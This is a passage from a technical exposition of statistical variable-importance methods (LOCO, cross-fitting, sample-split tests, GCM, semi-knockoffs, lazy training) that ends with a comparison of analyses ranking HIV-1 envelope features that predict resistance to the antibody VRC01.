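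The second part can be small even though flexible learners usually approach f₀ more slowly than 1/√n. V reaches its maximum at f₀, and a curve is nearly flat close to its maximum, so a small change in the function hardly changes the score. Under squared error, the shortfall is the average of (f̂ − μ)². A typical prediction error of 0.1 therefore gives a shortfall of 0.01, and an error of 0.01 gives one of only 0.0001.

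This is the reason for the n^(−1/4) condition mentioned earlier, which makes the shortfall negligible compared with the sampling noise. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so the condition is much weaker than requiring an error of 0.01.

The flat maximum protects the difference between two scores, but not every formula for the same quantity. Under squared error, we could also estimate the importance by averaging (f̂ − f̂₋ₛ)², since its true value is the average of (μ − μ₋ₛ)². Suppose that in the two-coin example the reduced model is perfect, but the full model exaggerates the effect of X₂, moving each prediction by 0.12 instead of 0.10. The average squared difference is then 0.0144, which is 44% above the true importance of 0.01. The difference in scores is 0.01 − 0.02² = 0.0096, only 4% too low. The two estimates are related by

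(Y − f̂₋ₛ)² − (Y − f̂)² = (f̂ − f̂₋ₛ)² + 2(Y − f̂)(f̂ − f̂₋ₛ)

The last term averages to zero if f̂ is the conditional mean, and otherwise it removes most of the bias. Statisticians usually have to derive such a correction separately when they plug machine-learning fits into a formula, but subtracting scores already includes it.

The deviance measure has the same protection as long as the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, because the log-likelihood loss has no upper limit near those values.

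Accuracy and AUC need an additional condition, called a margin condition. For accuracy, the share of cases whose true probability is within t of 1/2 must be at most κt, for some constant κ. If a model's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than t, its classifications can differ from the best ones only in these cases, and each difference lowers the chance of a correct prediction by at most 2t. The total loss in accuracy is then at most 2κt², so it again depends on the square of the error. The condition fails if a block of cases has a probability of exactly 1/2, as in the exclusive-or example, where μ₋ₛ is 1/2 for everybody.

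For AUC, the condition applies to the difference in probability between two random cases. It fails when the features have only a few possible values, because many pairs of cases then have the same probability. In both conditions, t is the model's largest error for any case, whereas R-squared depends only on the average squared error. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, two cases with equal probabilities can be ranked in either order without lowering the AUC.

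### Why the models need new cases

The remainder r is small only if overfitting to the scoring cases does not inflate the trained model's score. In the extreme case, a model memorises its training data. If the features are continuous, it predicts every training case perfectly with or without group s, so every group appears to have zero importance when the model is scored on those cases. Less extreme overfitting can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether it inflates the full model's score or the reduced model's score more.

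One way to control r is to limit the complexity of the trained functions with a Donsker condition, but random forests and boosted trees often violate it. Cross-fitting removes the need for this condition by scoring each model only on cases that were not used to train it. The folds rotate, so every case still contributes to the estimate.

Williamson and colleagues tested the effect of cross-fitting in their probit simulation, in which both X₁ and X₂ matter. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 4,000 cases. The learners were probit regression (which has the correct form here), a generalized additive model (which adds up smooth curves), a random forest and the Super Learner. With five-fold cross-fitting, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy importance approached 95% for all four learners as the samples grew. Without it, the two simpler learners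 did equally well, but the intervals from the random forest and the Super Learner still missed the true value too often, even as the samples grew. The results were worst for AUC importance. Without cross-fitting, the random forest's intervals contained the true value in at most half of the data sets at every sample size, and in almost none at some sizes.

With 500 cases and 50 to 200 features, of which still only two mattered, even the cross-fitted estimates of importance for those two were biased, and the bias grew with the number of features. With 3,000 cases, the intervals performed well again. Correlation between useful and useless features did not change this pattern much, although estimating the importance of correlated features as a group helped in the smaller samples.

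### Standard errors and confidence intervals

We calculate the standard error from the influence function φ, which gives each case's contribution to the estimate. In large samples, the estimate minus the true importance is approximately the average of φ over the n cases, so the standard error is the standard deviation of φ divided by √n.

For R-squared, the influence function is

φ(x, y) = [(y − μ₋ₛ(x))² − (y − μ(x))²] / Var(Y) − ψₛ (y − E[Y])² / Var(Y)

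The first term is the extra squared error for this case when we withhold the group, as a share of the outcome's variance. The second term is there because we also have to estimate Var(Y) from the data. Each term averages to ψₛ over the population, so φ averages to zero, as an influence function must. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, give an equivalent formula. (The version in the appendix of Williamson and colleagues' paper averages to 2ψₛ, which must be a slip.)

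For accuracy, φ is 1 − ψₛ if only the full classifier is correct, −1 − ψₛ if only the reduced classifier is correct, and −ψₛ if both are right or both are wrong. For AUC, the contribution of a positive case depends on the share of negative cases it outranks under each model, and the contribution of a negative case depends on the share of positive cases that outrank it.

In practice, we replace μ and μ₋ₛ with the trained models, calculate φ on the held-out folds, and let τ̂ be the estimated standard deviation of φ. The 95% confidence interval is

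ψ̂ₛ ± 1.96 × τ̂/√n

For the second coin, R-squared importance is 0.04 and φ has a standard deviation of 0.31. With 1,000 cases and well-fitted models, the standard error is about 0.01, so an estimate of 0.04 would have an interval from 0.02 to 0.06.

Under the conditions above, Williamson and colleagues prove that the estimator is efficient, meaning roughly that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples without further assumptions about the population. The standard error also has to come from held-out cases. When Williamson and colleagues combined cross-fitted estimates with standard errors from the training cases, the intervals were too narrow.

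A bootstrap can replace the formula for φ. We resample the scored cases with replacement and recalculate the difference in scores each time. Because errors in the models matter so little, we can do this without retraining them, which saves a great deal of computing. In Williamson and colleagues' simulations, the bootstrap intervals performed about as well as those from the influence function.

### Why ordinary intervals fail at zero

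If a group has zero R-squared importance, μ and μ₋ₛ are the same function. The two squared errors in the formula for φ are then equal for every case, and ψₛ is zero, so φ is zero everywhere. The sampling noise that normally dominates the estimate is gone, and only the errors of the two trained models remain. These errors depend on the learner and generally do not follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the full model is perfect and the outcome's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the reduced model is typically wrong by 0.1 with 1,000 cases and by 0.01 with a million, so its error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The estimated importance, in units of squared error, then behaves as follows.

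| Cases | Average estimate | Standard error | Average estimate in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10 |

The estimate approaches zero, but its standard error shrinks faster, so an ordinary test would usually reject the true hypothesis of zero importance with 1,000 cases and almost always with a million. If the full model were the less accurate of the two, the estimates would be negative and the test would hardly ever reject, but neither this result nor the rejections would be evidence about the feature.

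### Sample splitting

The solution Williamson and colleagues propose is to score the two models on different cases. The full model's score and the reduced model's score each have ordinary sampling noise, even if the group has zero importance. When the scores come from separate cases, the noise in one cannot cancel the noise in the other. The difference is therefore approximately normal with a standard error that does not vanish:

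SE = √(η²/n₁ + η₋ₛ²/n₂)

Here η and η₋ₛ are the standard deviations of the influence functions of the two scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on which we score the full and the reduced model. The only exception is when all the features together predict nothing, because the noise in each score may then vanish too.

The test uses both cross-fitting, which scores each model on cases it was not trained on, and sample splitting, which scores the full and reduced models on different cases. With six folds, for example, Williamson and colleagues' algorithm scores full models on three folds and reduced models on the other three. It trains each model on the five folds not used to score it.

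To test for zero importance at the 5% level, we reject if the estimated importance is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. Equivalently, we reject if zero lies below the one-sided 95% interval, which runs upwards from ψ̂ₛ − 1.645 × SE. Williamson and colleagues' text states this rule in reverse. A two-sided interval from the split data is also valid at zero, but using it as a test loses power because importance cannot be negative.

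The test also works with a minimum relevant size β instead of zero. We then reject if

(ψ̂ₛ − β) / SE > 1.645

Suppose a hospital considers any gain in AUC up to 0.01 too small to matter, and the estimated gain from a new test is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.008. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors above 0.01, so the hospital can conclude that the gain exceeds 0.01. Sample splitting is still necessary, because the hypothesis that the importance is at most 0.01 includes the case where it is exactly zero.

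In the simulations, Williamson and colleagues added two useless features to the probit model. With cross-fitting, the accuracy-based test of a useless feature rejected zero importance in about 5% of data sets, as it should. Without cross-fitting, it rejected too often, even though the scoring cases were split. With the random forest and AUC, standard errors from the training cases also produced far too many false rejections.

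### What sample splitting costs

In these simulations, the test nearly always detected X₂, but an accuracy importance of 0.236 is easy to detect. Weaker features are much harder to detect after sample splitting, as we can calculate for the two coins if we assume perfectly fitted models, 1,000 cases and R-squared as the measure.

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Standard error with sample splitting | 0.043 | 0.058 |
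| Chance that the test rejects | nearly 100% | 17% |

Without sample splitting, the standard error for X₂ would be 0.01, about a sixth as large. Most of the variation in a score comes from outcomes that no model can predict. When both models predict the same cases, most of this noise cancels in the difference, but with separate cases the noise from the two scores accumulates. The hospital would need about 13,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting X₂.

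Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that a feature is useless. Someone who knows in advance that the importance is positive can skip the splitting and use the narrower interval. But choosing between the two intervals after seeing the estimate would not be valid, because the narrower one would then be used for some features whose importance is zero. Williamson and colleagues call a more powerful test "an important unresolved need". They suggest averaging over several random splits or choosing the sizes of the two parts more carefully.

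### Other tests of zero importance

One way to avoid the problem is to test a quantity whose estimate still varies from sample to sample when its true value is zero. The Generalized Covariance Measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters proposed in 2018, uses two regressions. One predicts the outcome from all features except Xⱼ, and the other predicts Xⱼ from the same features. For each case, we multiply the two prediction errors, and the test statistic is the average of these products divided by its standard error. If Xⱼ adds no information about the outcome, the products average to zero but still vary from case to case, so an ordinary normal test is valid without sample splitting.

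Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compare the GCM with LOCO by dividing the standard deviation of each estimate by its mean. Suppose the outcome is linear in the features with noise variance σ², and let X̃ⱼ be the part of Xⱼ that the other features cannot predict. The ratio for the GCM is

√(Var(X̃ⱼ²) + σ² E[X̃ⱼ²]/βⱼ²) / (√n E[X̃ⱼ²])

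For LOCO, the formula is the same except that the noise term, σ² E[X̃ⱼ²]/βⱼ², is multiplied by 4. LOCO is therefore always less precise in a linear model, and when the noise term dominates, it needs almost four times as many cases for the same relative precision. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.9, it needs 3.2 times as many. Sample splitting, which this comparison leaves out, makes LOCO's disadvantage much larger. For the second coin and 1,000 cases, the average product is about 8 standard errors from zero, while the sample-split estimate is 0.7.

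Because the GCM tests a covariance, it detects only an overall upward or downward trend and would miss the blood marker completely. Zheng and Raskutti prove that, when the outcome is a sum of curves, the GCM is more efficient than LOCO only if the feature is sufficiently correlated with its own effect. In one of their simulations, eight of 20 features mattered, and the GCM generally found more of them than LOCO did. But the condition failed for two of the eight, which acted through a square and a cosine, both symmetric around zero. The GCM also requires 2p models for p features, compared with p + 1 for LOCO, and its covariance does not measure how much predictiveness would be lost without the feature.

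Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, propose a test that works with any trained model and needs no separate test data. It creates two artificial versions of feature j:

- The first starts from a prediction of the feature based on the other features, and adds a prediction error from a randomly chosen case.
- The second is made in the same way, except that the outcome also helps to predict the feature.

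The test compares the model's loss on the two versions, case by case. If the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, the outcome does not help to predict it, so both versions have the same distribution and each should have the lower loss equally often. If the feature carries information about the outcome, the second version is usually closer to the real values and tends to have a lower loss. The comparison does not use the real values, so it doesn't matter that the model trained on them.

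Semi-knockoffs give exact p-values if we know the two functions that predict the feature. When we have to estimate them, the guarantee is only approximate, and part of the argument for it is still a conjecture. In simulations with 300 cases and 50 features, semi-knockoffs detected more features than methods that set data aside. LOCO with sample splitting had low power and, in one setting, too many false rejections, which suggests its large-sample theory is unreliable at this size. However, semi-knockoffs predict only the average value of a numerical feature, so they can miss a feature that matters, much as the GCM can. The average level of the blood marker is the same among patients who return and those who do not, so the two artificial versions would have the same distribution.

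Squared-error importance loses its sampling noise at zero because it squares the difference between two functions, and a square is flat at zero. In their work on treatment effects, Morzywołek and colleagues instead test the difference itself, which can be positive or negative, so zero is no longer at the edge of the possible values. Estimating a whole function precisely enough for such a test is usually impossible, so they first smooth the difference by averaging it over people with similar features. With suitable weights, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original difference is. This gives a valid test that can also detect effects in opposite directions.

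### Intervals for the top-ranked features

Researchers often estimate the importance of many features and report only the highest estimates. These tend to be too high, because a feature is more likely to reach the top when its error is positive. Suppose ten features all have an importance of 0.02, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.01. The largest of the ten estimates is 0.035 on average. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this selection, so they miss the true value too often for the top features.

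Bakshi and colleagues correct for the selection by adding randomness to it. To select the top k features, they draw a set of k at random, with probabilities that strongly favour sets with high total estimated importance. Because they know these probabilities exactly, they can calculate how the selection changed the distribution of each estimate and adjust the interval to match. The resulting 95% intervals are valid in large samples, even among only the data sets in which the same features would be selected. The analyst decides in advance how far, on average, the selected set may fall below the best one.

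In simulations that selected the top three features by R-squared importance, intervals from an older method with the same kind of guarantee were 3.5 times as long as the new method's when the features were close in importance, and 2.3 times as long when they were clearly separated. Selecting features on one half of the data and estimating their importance on the other half is simpler, but it selected worse features. The theory behind the new method relies on dividing each estimate by its standard error, so it does not cover features with exactly zero importance.

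### Avoiding full retraining

With 60 features and five folds, estimating the importance of every feature without sample splitting requires fitting five full models and 300 reduced ones, which takes a lot of computation for large neural networks. Minipatch LOCO reduces the computation by averaging many small models. Another shortcut, which Zheng and Raskutti call dropout, keeps the full model and replaces the feature with its average. They treat it as estimating the same quantity as LOCO, but in the earlier example with two correlated features it would give 1 instead of 0.19.

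Lazy training, which Gao and colleagues applied to variable importance in 2022, starts in the same way but then adjusts the network. Let h be the trained network's prediction and x⁽ʲ⁾ a case in which the average has replaced feature j. For small changes ω in the network's weights, the prediction changes by approximately ω · ∇h(x⁽ʲ⁾), where ∇h is the gradient with respect to the weights. The method chooses the ω that minimises

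average of [y − h(x⁽ʲ⁾) − ω · ∇h(x⁽ʲ⁾)]² + λ‖ω‖²

The adjustment is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and is much faster than training a network. Unlike dropout, it allows the other features to replace the missing one. Zheng and Raskutti state that, for suitable wide networks, the lazy estimate has the same large-sample variance as LOCO. The method needs gradients, so it does not apply to random forests.

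Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend the method to yes/no outcomes with log-likelihood and a penalised logistic regression. They also prove a stronger bound on the error from the shortcut. The earlier bound allowed this error to be as large as the sampling noise, which could shift a confidence interval away from the true value. Under the new bound, the error becomes negligible compared with the noise as the sample grows. The shortcut does not remove the problem at zero importance, so a test still needs sample splitting or another remedy.

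### Outcomes that are only partly observed

Subtracting scores is not enough when we cannot score every prediction directly, because some outcomes are missing, because we are evaluating treatment rules and see each patient's result only under the treatment they received, or because the study ends before some participants have had the event. When the measure is accuracy and some outcomes are missing, Williamson and colleagues train two further models: g(x), the probability that the outcome is recorded, and Q(x), the probability that the prediction is correct. Every patient contributes Q(x) to the score, and a patient with a recorded outcome also contributes a correction, (C − Q(x))/g(x), where C is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not. If a quarter of similar patients have recorded outcomes, each of their corrections counts four times. This correction is valid if, among patients with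 the same features, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on its value, and if every type of patient has some chance of a recorded outcome. The correction for treatment rules has the same form, but g is the probability of receiving the treatment that the rule recommends and Q is the expected outcome under it. For survival times, Wolock and colleagues derive a correction from models of the time to the event and the time until observation ends. These models must include any feature that affects how long people stay in the study, even if its importance is not of interest, and the measure can only cover a period in which some people of every type remain under observation. Their estimator, available in the R package survML, is doubly robust: an error in one of the two models need not bias the result if the other is correct.

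## An application: which parts of HIV-1 predict resistance to an antibody

VRC01 is an antibody that neutralises more than 80% of tested HIV-1 strains. It attaches to the envelope protein on the virus's surface, in the region that binds to CD4, the receptor the virus uses to enter human cells. Strains differ in this protein, and some are resistant to VRC01. Four papers use the same 611 viruses to estimate which parts of the envelope best predict resistance. They differ in the outcome, the measure, the learner and the reference set, so we can compare them to see how much these choices matter in practice.

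### The data and the reason for a ranking

*Prediction of VRC01 neutralization sensitivity by HIV-1 gp160 sequence features* (Magaret, Benkeser and colleagues, 2019) uses data from CATNAP, a public database of antibody tests. Each case is a pseudovirus, a laboratory-made virus with the envelope protein of a real HIV strain. The main measurement is the IC50, the concentration of VRC01 that halves the virus's replication. The paper classes 16% of the viruses, or about 98, as resistant because even the highest concentration tested did not halve their replication.

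Most of the roughly 800 features record whether the virus has a certain amino acid at a certain position. For example, "456 is R" means that position 456 holds arginine. Others record where sugars can attach to the protein, the viral subtype, or the length of a region. Magaret and colleagues sorted the features into 13 groups, and two later analyses treat geographic region as a fourteenth. The groups overlap heavily. The VRC01 footprint, where the antibody touches the envelope, has 26 positions in the data, and 18 of them are also CD4 binding sites. The group of exposed sites, which lie on the protein's surface, has 22 positions, all but one in the footprint.

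The researchers wanted a ranking for the Antibody Mediated Prevention (AMP) trials, two clinical trials that tested whether infusions of VRC01 protect people from HIV. They planned a "sieve analysis", which compares the viruses that infected people on VRC01 with those that infected people on placebo, to find out which features help a virus get past the antibody. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so p-values would have to be below 0.00006 if 800 features were tested, but only below 0.0012 if 42 were. *Application of the SLAPNAP statistical learning tool* justifies concentrating on top-ranked features on the grounds that a smaller correction leaves the trials with more statistical power.

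### Removing a group or adding it

Magaret and colleagues measured R-squared importance by removing each group from the full set of features. They split the viruses into halves and analysed each half with the Super Learner. To approximate μ₋ₛ, they trained the reduced model to predict the full model's predictions instead of the outcomes, which works because μ₋ₛ is the average of μ given the remaining features. The footprint and the CD4 binding sites were the two most important groups for predicting both resistance and the logarithm of the IC50.

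Williamson and colleagues made several changes, including to the outcome. By then, efficacy in the AMP trials had been estimated at 75.4% against the most sensitive viruses, those with an IC80 (the concentration for an 80% reduction) below 1 microgram per millilitre. The IC80 was missing for about 30% of the 611 viruses, so they predicted whether the IC50 was below the same threshold instead. The earlier and new outcomes classify 137 viruses differently, because these are neither resistant by the earlier definition nor sensitive by the new one.

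The analysis measured each group's importance as the gain in accuracy or AUC from adding the group to geographic region, rather than the loss from removing it from the full set of features. With 13 groups, the corrected threshold for the sample-split test was 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. Five groups had p-values below it when importance was measured by AUC.

| Group | p-value under AUC |
|---|---|
| CD4 binding sites | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
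| VRC01 footprint | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exposed sites | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Covarying sites (outside the footprint, but varying together with it) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Glycosylation sites (where sugars can attach) | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The same five groups ranked highest under accuracy. But when Williamson and colleagues returned to the resistance outcome and withheld each group while keeping all the other features, only the footprint's importance was statistically significant, and only under AUC (p = 0.0006).

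Most of this difference probably comes from the reference set. When we add groups to geographic region, the positions that the footprint shares with the CD4 binding sites count fully towards both. When we remove the CD4 binding sites from the full set of features, eight footprint positions and all the covarying sites remain and can replace some of the lost information. The change of outcome is a less likely explanation, because the Super Learner predicted resistance (AUC 0.90) better than it predicted an IC50 below 1 (AUC 0.83). However, only 16% of the viruses are resistant, which makes the estimates noisier and caps accuracy importance at 0.16. The sample-split test also has low power, so the other 12 groups may still improve prediction.

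### A fitted-model method on overlapping groups

Zhao and Williamson kept the newer outcome, an IC50 below 1, but removed the groups from the full feature set, one at a time, and measured the loss in predictiveness using squared error. They estimated population importance and also applied minipatch LOCO, the fitted-model method that averages many small models. Both methods ranked the footprint, the CD4 binding sites and the exposed sites among the most important groups, and both estimated the importance of viral geometry (the lengths of envelope regions) as near zero. The intervals were at the 90% level and were not corrected for testing 14 groups, so they are weaker evidence than the p-values above.

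Both methods used logistic regression with a lasso penalty as the learner. For the same outcome, Williamson and colleagues' Super Learner had given lasso-type models almost no weight and relied on random forests and boosted trees. A lasso without interaction terms could miss sites that matter only in combination, but the top three groups were the same as before.

A group of sites where sugars may affect VRC01 in particular ranked high only under minipatch LOCO. Zhao and Williamson suggest that these sites were useful to the fitted models, possibly because they overlap with or complement other groups. Minipatch LOCO could also produce this ranking because it discards every model that used any feature of the withheld group. In Magaret and colleagues' lists, the VRC01-specific sugar sites share position 460 with the footprint, the CD4 binding sites and the exposed sites, and share other positions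 with two more groups. If Zhao and Williamson's groups have the same positions, withholding the sugar sites also withholds features of five other groups.

Requiring models to exclude all six groups also leaves very few to average. Each of the 2,000 minipatches used 95% of the viruses and five of the 14 groups. About 100 models did not train on any given virus, and only about 3% of those would exclude all six groups. The prediction without the sugar sites would then average about three models, compared with about 100 for the full prediction. This alone could increase the error and make the sugar sites look important.

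### Giving credit to correlated sites

Du and colleagues returned to the resistance outcome and calculated disentangled scores, which also count the information a feature shares with others. The covarying sites, the VRC01-specific sugar sites and the footprint had the highest scores. The CD4 binding sites, the exposed sites and two other glycosylation groups had smaller but significant scores. The ranks were fairly stable when Du and colleagues varied the amount of smoothing in the method.

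The covarying sites rank first here, although they did not pass Williamson and colleagues' test when removed from all the features. Magaret and colleagues chose these sites because they vary together with the footprint, so a measure that counts proxies as important should score them highly even if only the footprint affects resistance. A group's disentangled score is also the sum of its members' scores, so many weakly informative sites can add up to a large total. However, Du and colleagues report that most of this group's score comes from its own hidden components, so the group may carry some information of its own.

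They warn that the scores do not show that a group is uniquely predictive or causally necessary. But they conclude that the "interplay" between the footprint and glycosylation is a primary determinant of sensitivity. High scores for both groups do not establish this, because two groups can each predict resistance without interacting.

### Findings that survive every choice

| Analysis | Outcome | Measure | Comparison | Leading groups |
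|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magaret and colleagues | Resistance; log IC50 | R-squared | Removed from all features | Footprint, CD4 binding sites |
| Williamson and colleagues, main analysis | IC50 below 1 | Accuracy, AUC | Added to region | CD4 binding sites, footprint, exposed, covarying and glycosylation sites |
| Williamson and colleagues, second analysis | Resistance | Accuracy, AUC | Removed from all features | Footprint, under AUC only |
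| Zhao and Williamson | IC50 below 1 | Squared error | Removed from all features | Footprint, CD4 binding sites, exposed sites |
| Du and colleagues | Resistance | Disentangled score | Credit shared among correlated features | Covarying sites, VRC01-specific sugar sites, footprint |

Only the footprint leads in every row. The CD4 binding sites come close, but they did not pass in Williamson and colleagues' second analysis, and Du and colleagues gave them a smaller score. Nearly all the exposed sites are in the footprint, so they are not really a separate finding. The rank of the covarying sites depends mostly on whether the measure counts shared information.

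These differences matter less for the sieve analysis than they seem to, because Williamson and colleagues recommend prioritising the top groups but including every group in secondary analyses. The agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent studies would be, since they all use the same viruses and any peculiarity of this sample affects every row.

### Why single sites are less stable

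Magaret and colleagues also estimated the importance of each feature by itself. The next table gives four of their results for the resistance outcome. The p-values come from separate logistic regressions that adjust only for geographic region.

| Feature | Estimated importance | Standard error | Rank | p-value, adjusting only for region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 is R | 0.045 | 0.030 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
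| 459 is G | 0.013 | 0.027 | 9 | 6 × 10⁻³³ |
| 458 is G | 0.003 | 0.027 | 97 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 156 is N | −0.005 | 0.027 | 442 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even the top-ranked feature has an estimated importance only 1.5 standard errors above zero, although it is clearly associated with resistance. The regression measures what the feature adds to region, while the importance measures what it adds to about 800 other features, many of which can replace it.

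The coding of the data makes this worse. A virus has only one amino acid at position 456, so if none of the other recorded amino acids is there, it almost certainly has arginine. The other features for this position therefore nearly determine "456 is R", and its population importance must be close to zero however much the position matters. Treating all the features for one position as a group would avoid this problem. Two features for position 156 are probably identical, since "156 is N" and the feature for a possible sugar attachment there have the same p-value to three digits. If so, each has zero importance.

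Different sets of features can also predict about equally well. In each half of the data, Magaret and colleagues trained a lasso on only five features and tested it on the other half. The AUCs were 0.865 and 0.845, about the same as for lasso models that could choose from all the features. Both sets of five contained "456 is R", "459 is G" and subtype C, but they differed in the other two features.

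Another problem is that the single-feature estimates for the logarithm of the IC50 are implausibly high. "655 is N" ranked 768th but had an estimated importance of 0.103, about five standard errors above zero. At least 767 other features had estimates as high or higher, yet all the features together explain only about 35% of the variance. The reduced models were probably further from their optimum than the full model, which inflated every estimate, so the values themselves are unusable.

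Magaret and colleagues included a feature in their final list of 42 if it met two conditions. It had to be in the top 50 by either population importance or a combination of the learners' own importance scores, and it had to be significant in the regression that adjusts for region. They added the regression because the sieve analysis may test sites one at a time, and a site that helps only alongside many others is of little use in such tests. Of the 35 features on the list for resistance, only five were in the top 50 by population importance.

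Zhao and Williamson found the same instability within the footprint. Their two methods agreed less on single features than on groups, and many of the intervals for population importance included zero. Positions 463, 465 and 466 were among those in both top-20 lists, whereas Magaret and colleagues' strongest results were at 456, 459 and 280. With 611 viruses, the group results are more reliable than those for single features.

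### Prediction and biological cause

A site can predict resistance without affecting it. Of the viruses in which a sugar can attach at position 156, 14% are resistant, compared with 51% of those in which it cannot. Lacking the sugar might make a virus resistant, or it might be more common in viral lineages that are resistant for another reason. Magaret and colleagues adjusted for geographic region and found that prediction remained about as good after they removed 76 closely related viruses, but this does not show which of the correlated sites causes resistance.

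The causal evidence comes from experiments. Earlier structural studies found that antibodies like VRC01 commonly contact the virus at positions 279, 280, 456 and 459. In the donor whose blood yielded VRC01, the virus escaped the antibody partly through a change at position 279. The statistical ranking agrees with these results but could not have established them.

A site can also be essential to the antibody but have no variable importance. VRC01 touches 35 positions on the envelope, but nine of these vary too little among the 611 viruses to be included in the data. A mutation at one of these nine might make a virus resistant, but the analysis would not detect it.

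The importances also depend on which viruses are in the database. Of the 611 viruses, 48% belong to subtype C and 13% to subtype B, the main subtypes in the regions of the two AMP trials, and the rest belong to other subtypes. The ranking might differ among the viruses that trial participants encountered.

Finally, all four papers predict the result of a laboratory test. Magaret and colleagues cite tissue experiments in which the test's results correlated moderately with protection in penile and cervical tissue but not in colorectal tissue. VRC01 may also protect people in ways the test does not measure, such as helping immune cells destroy the virus. The sieve analysis of the trials addresses whether the top-ranked sites affect protection in people.
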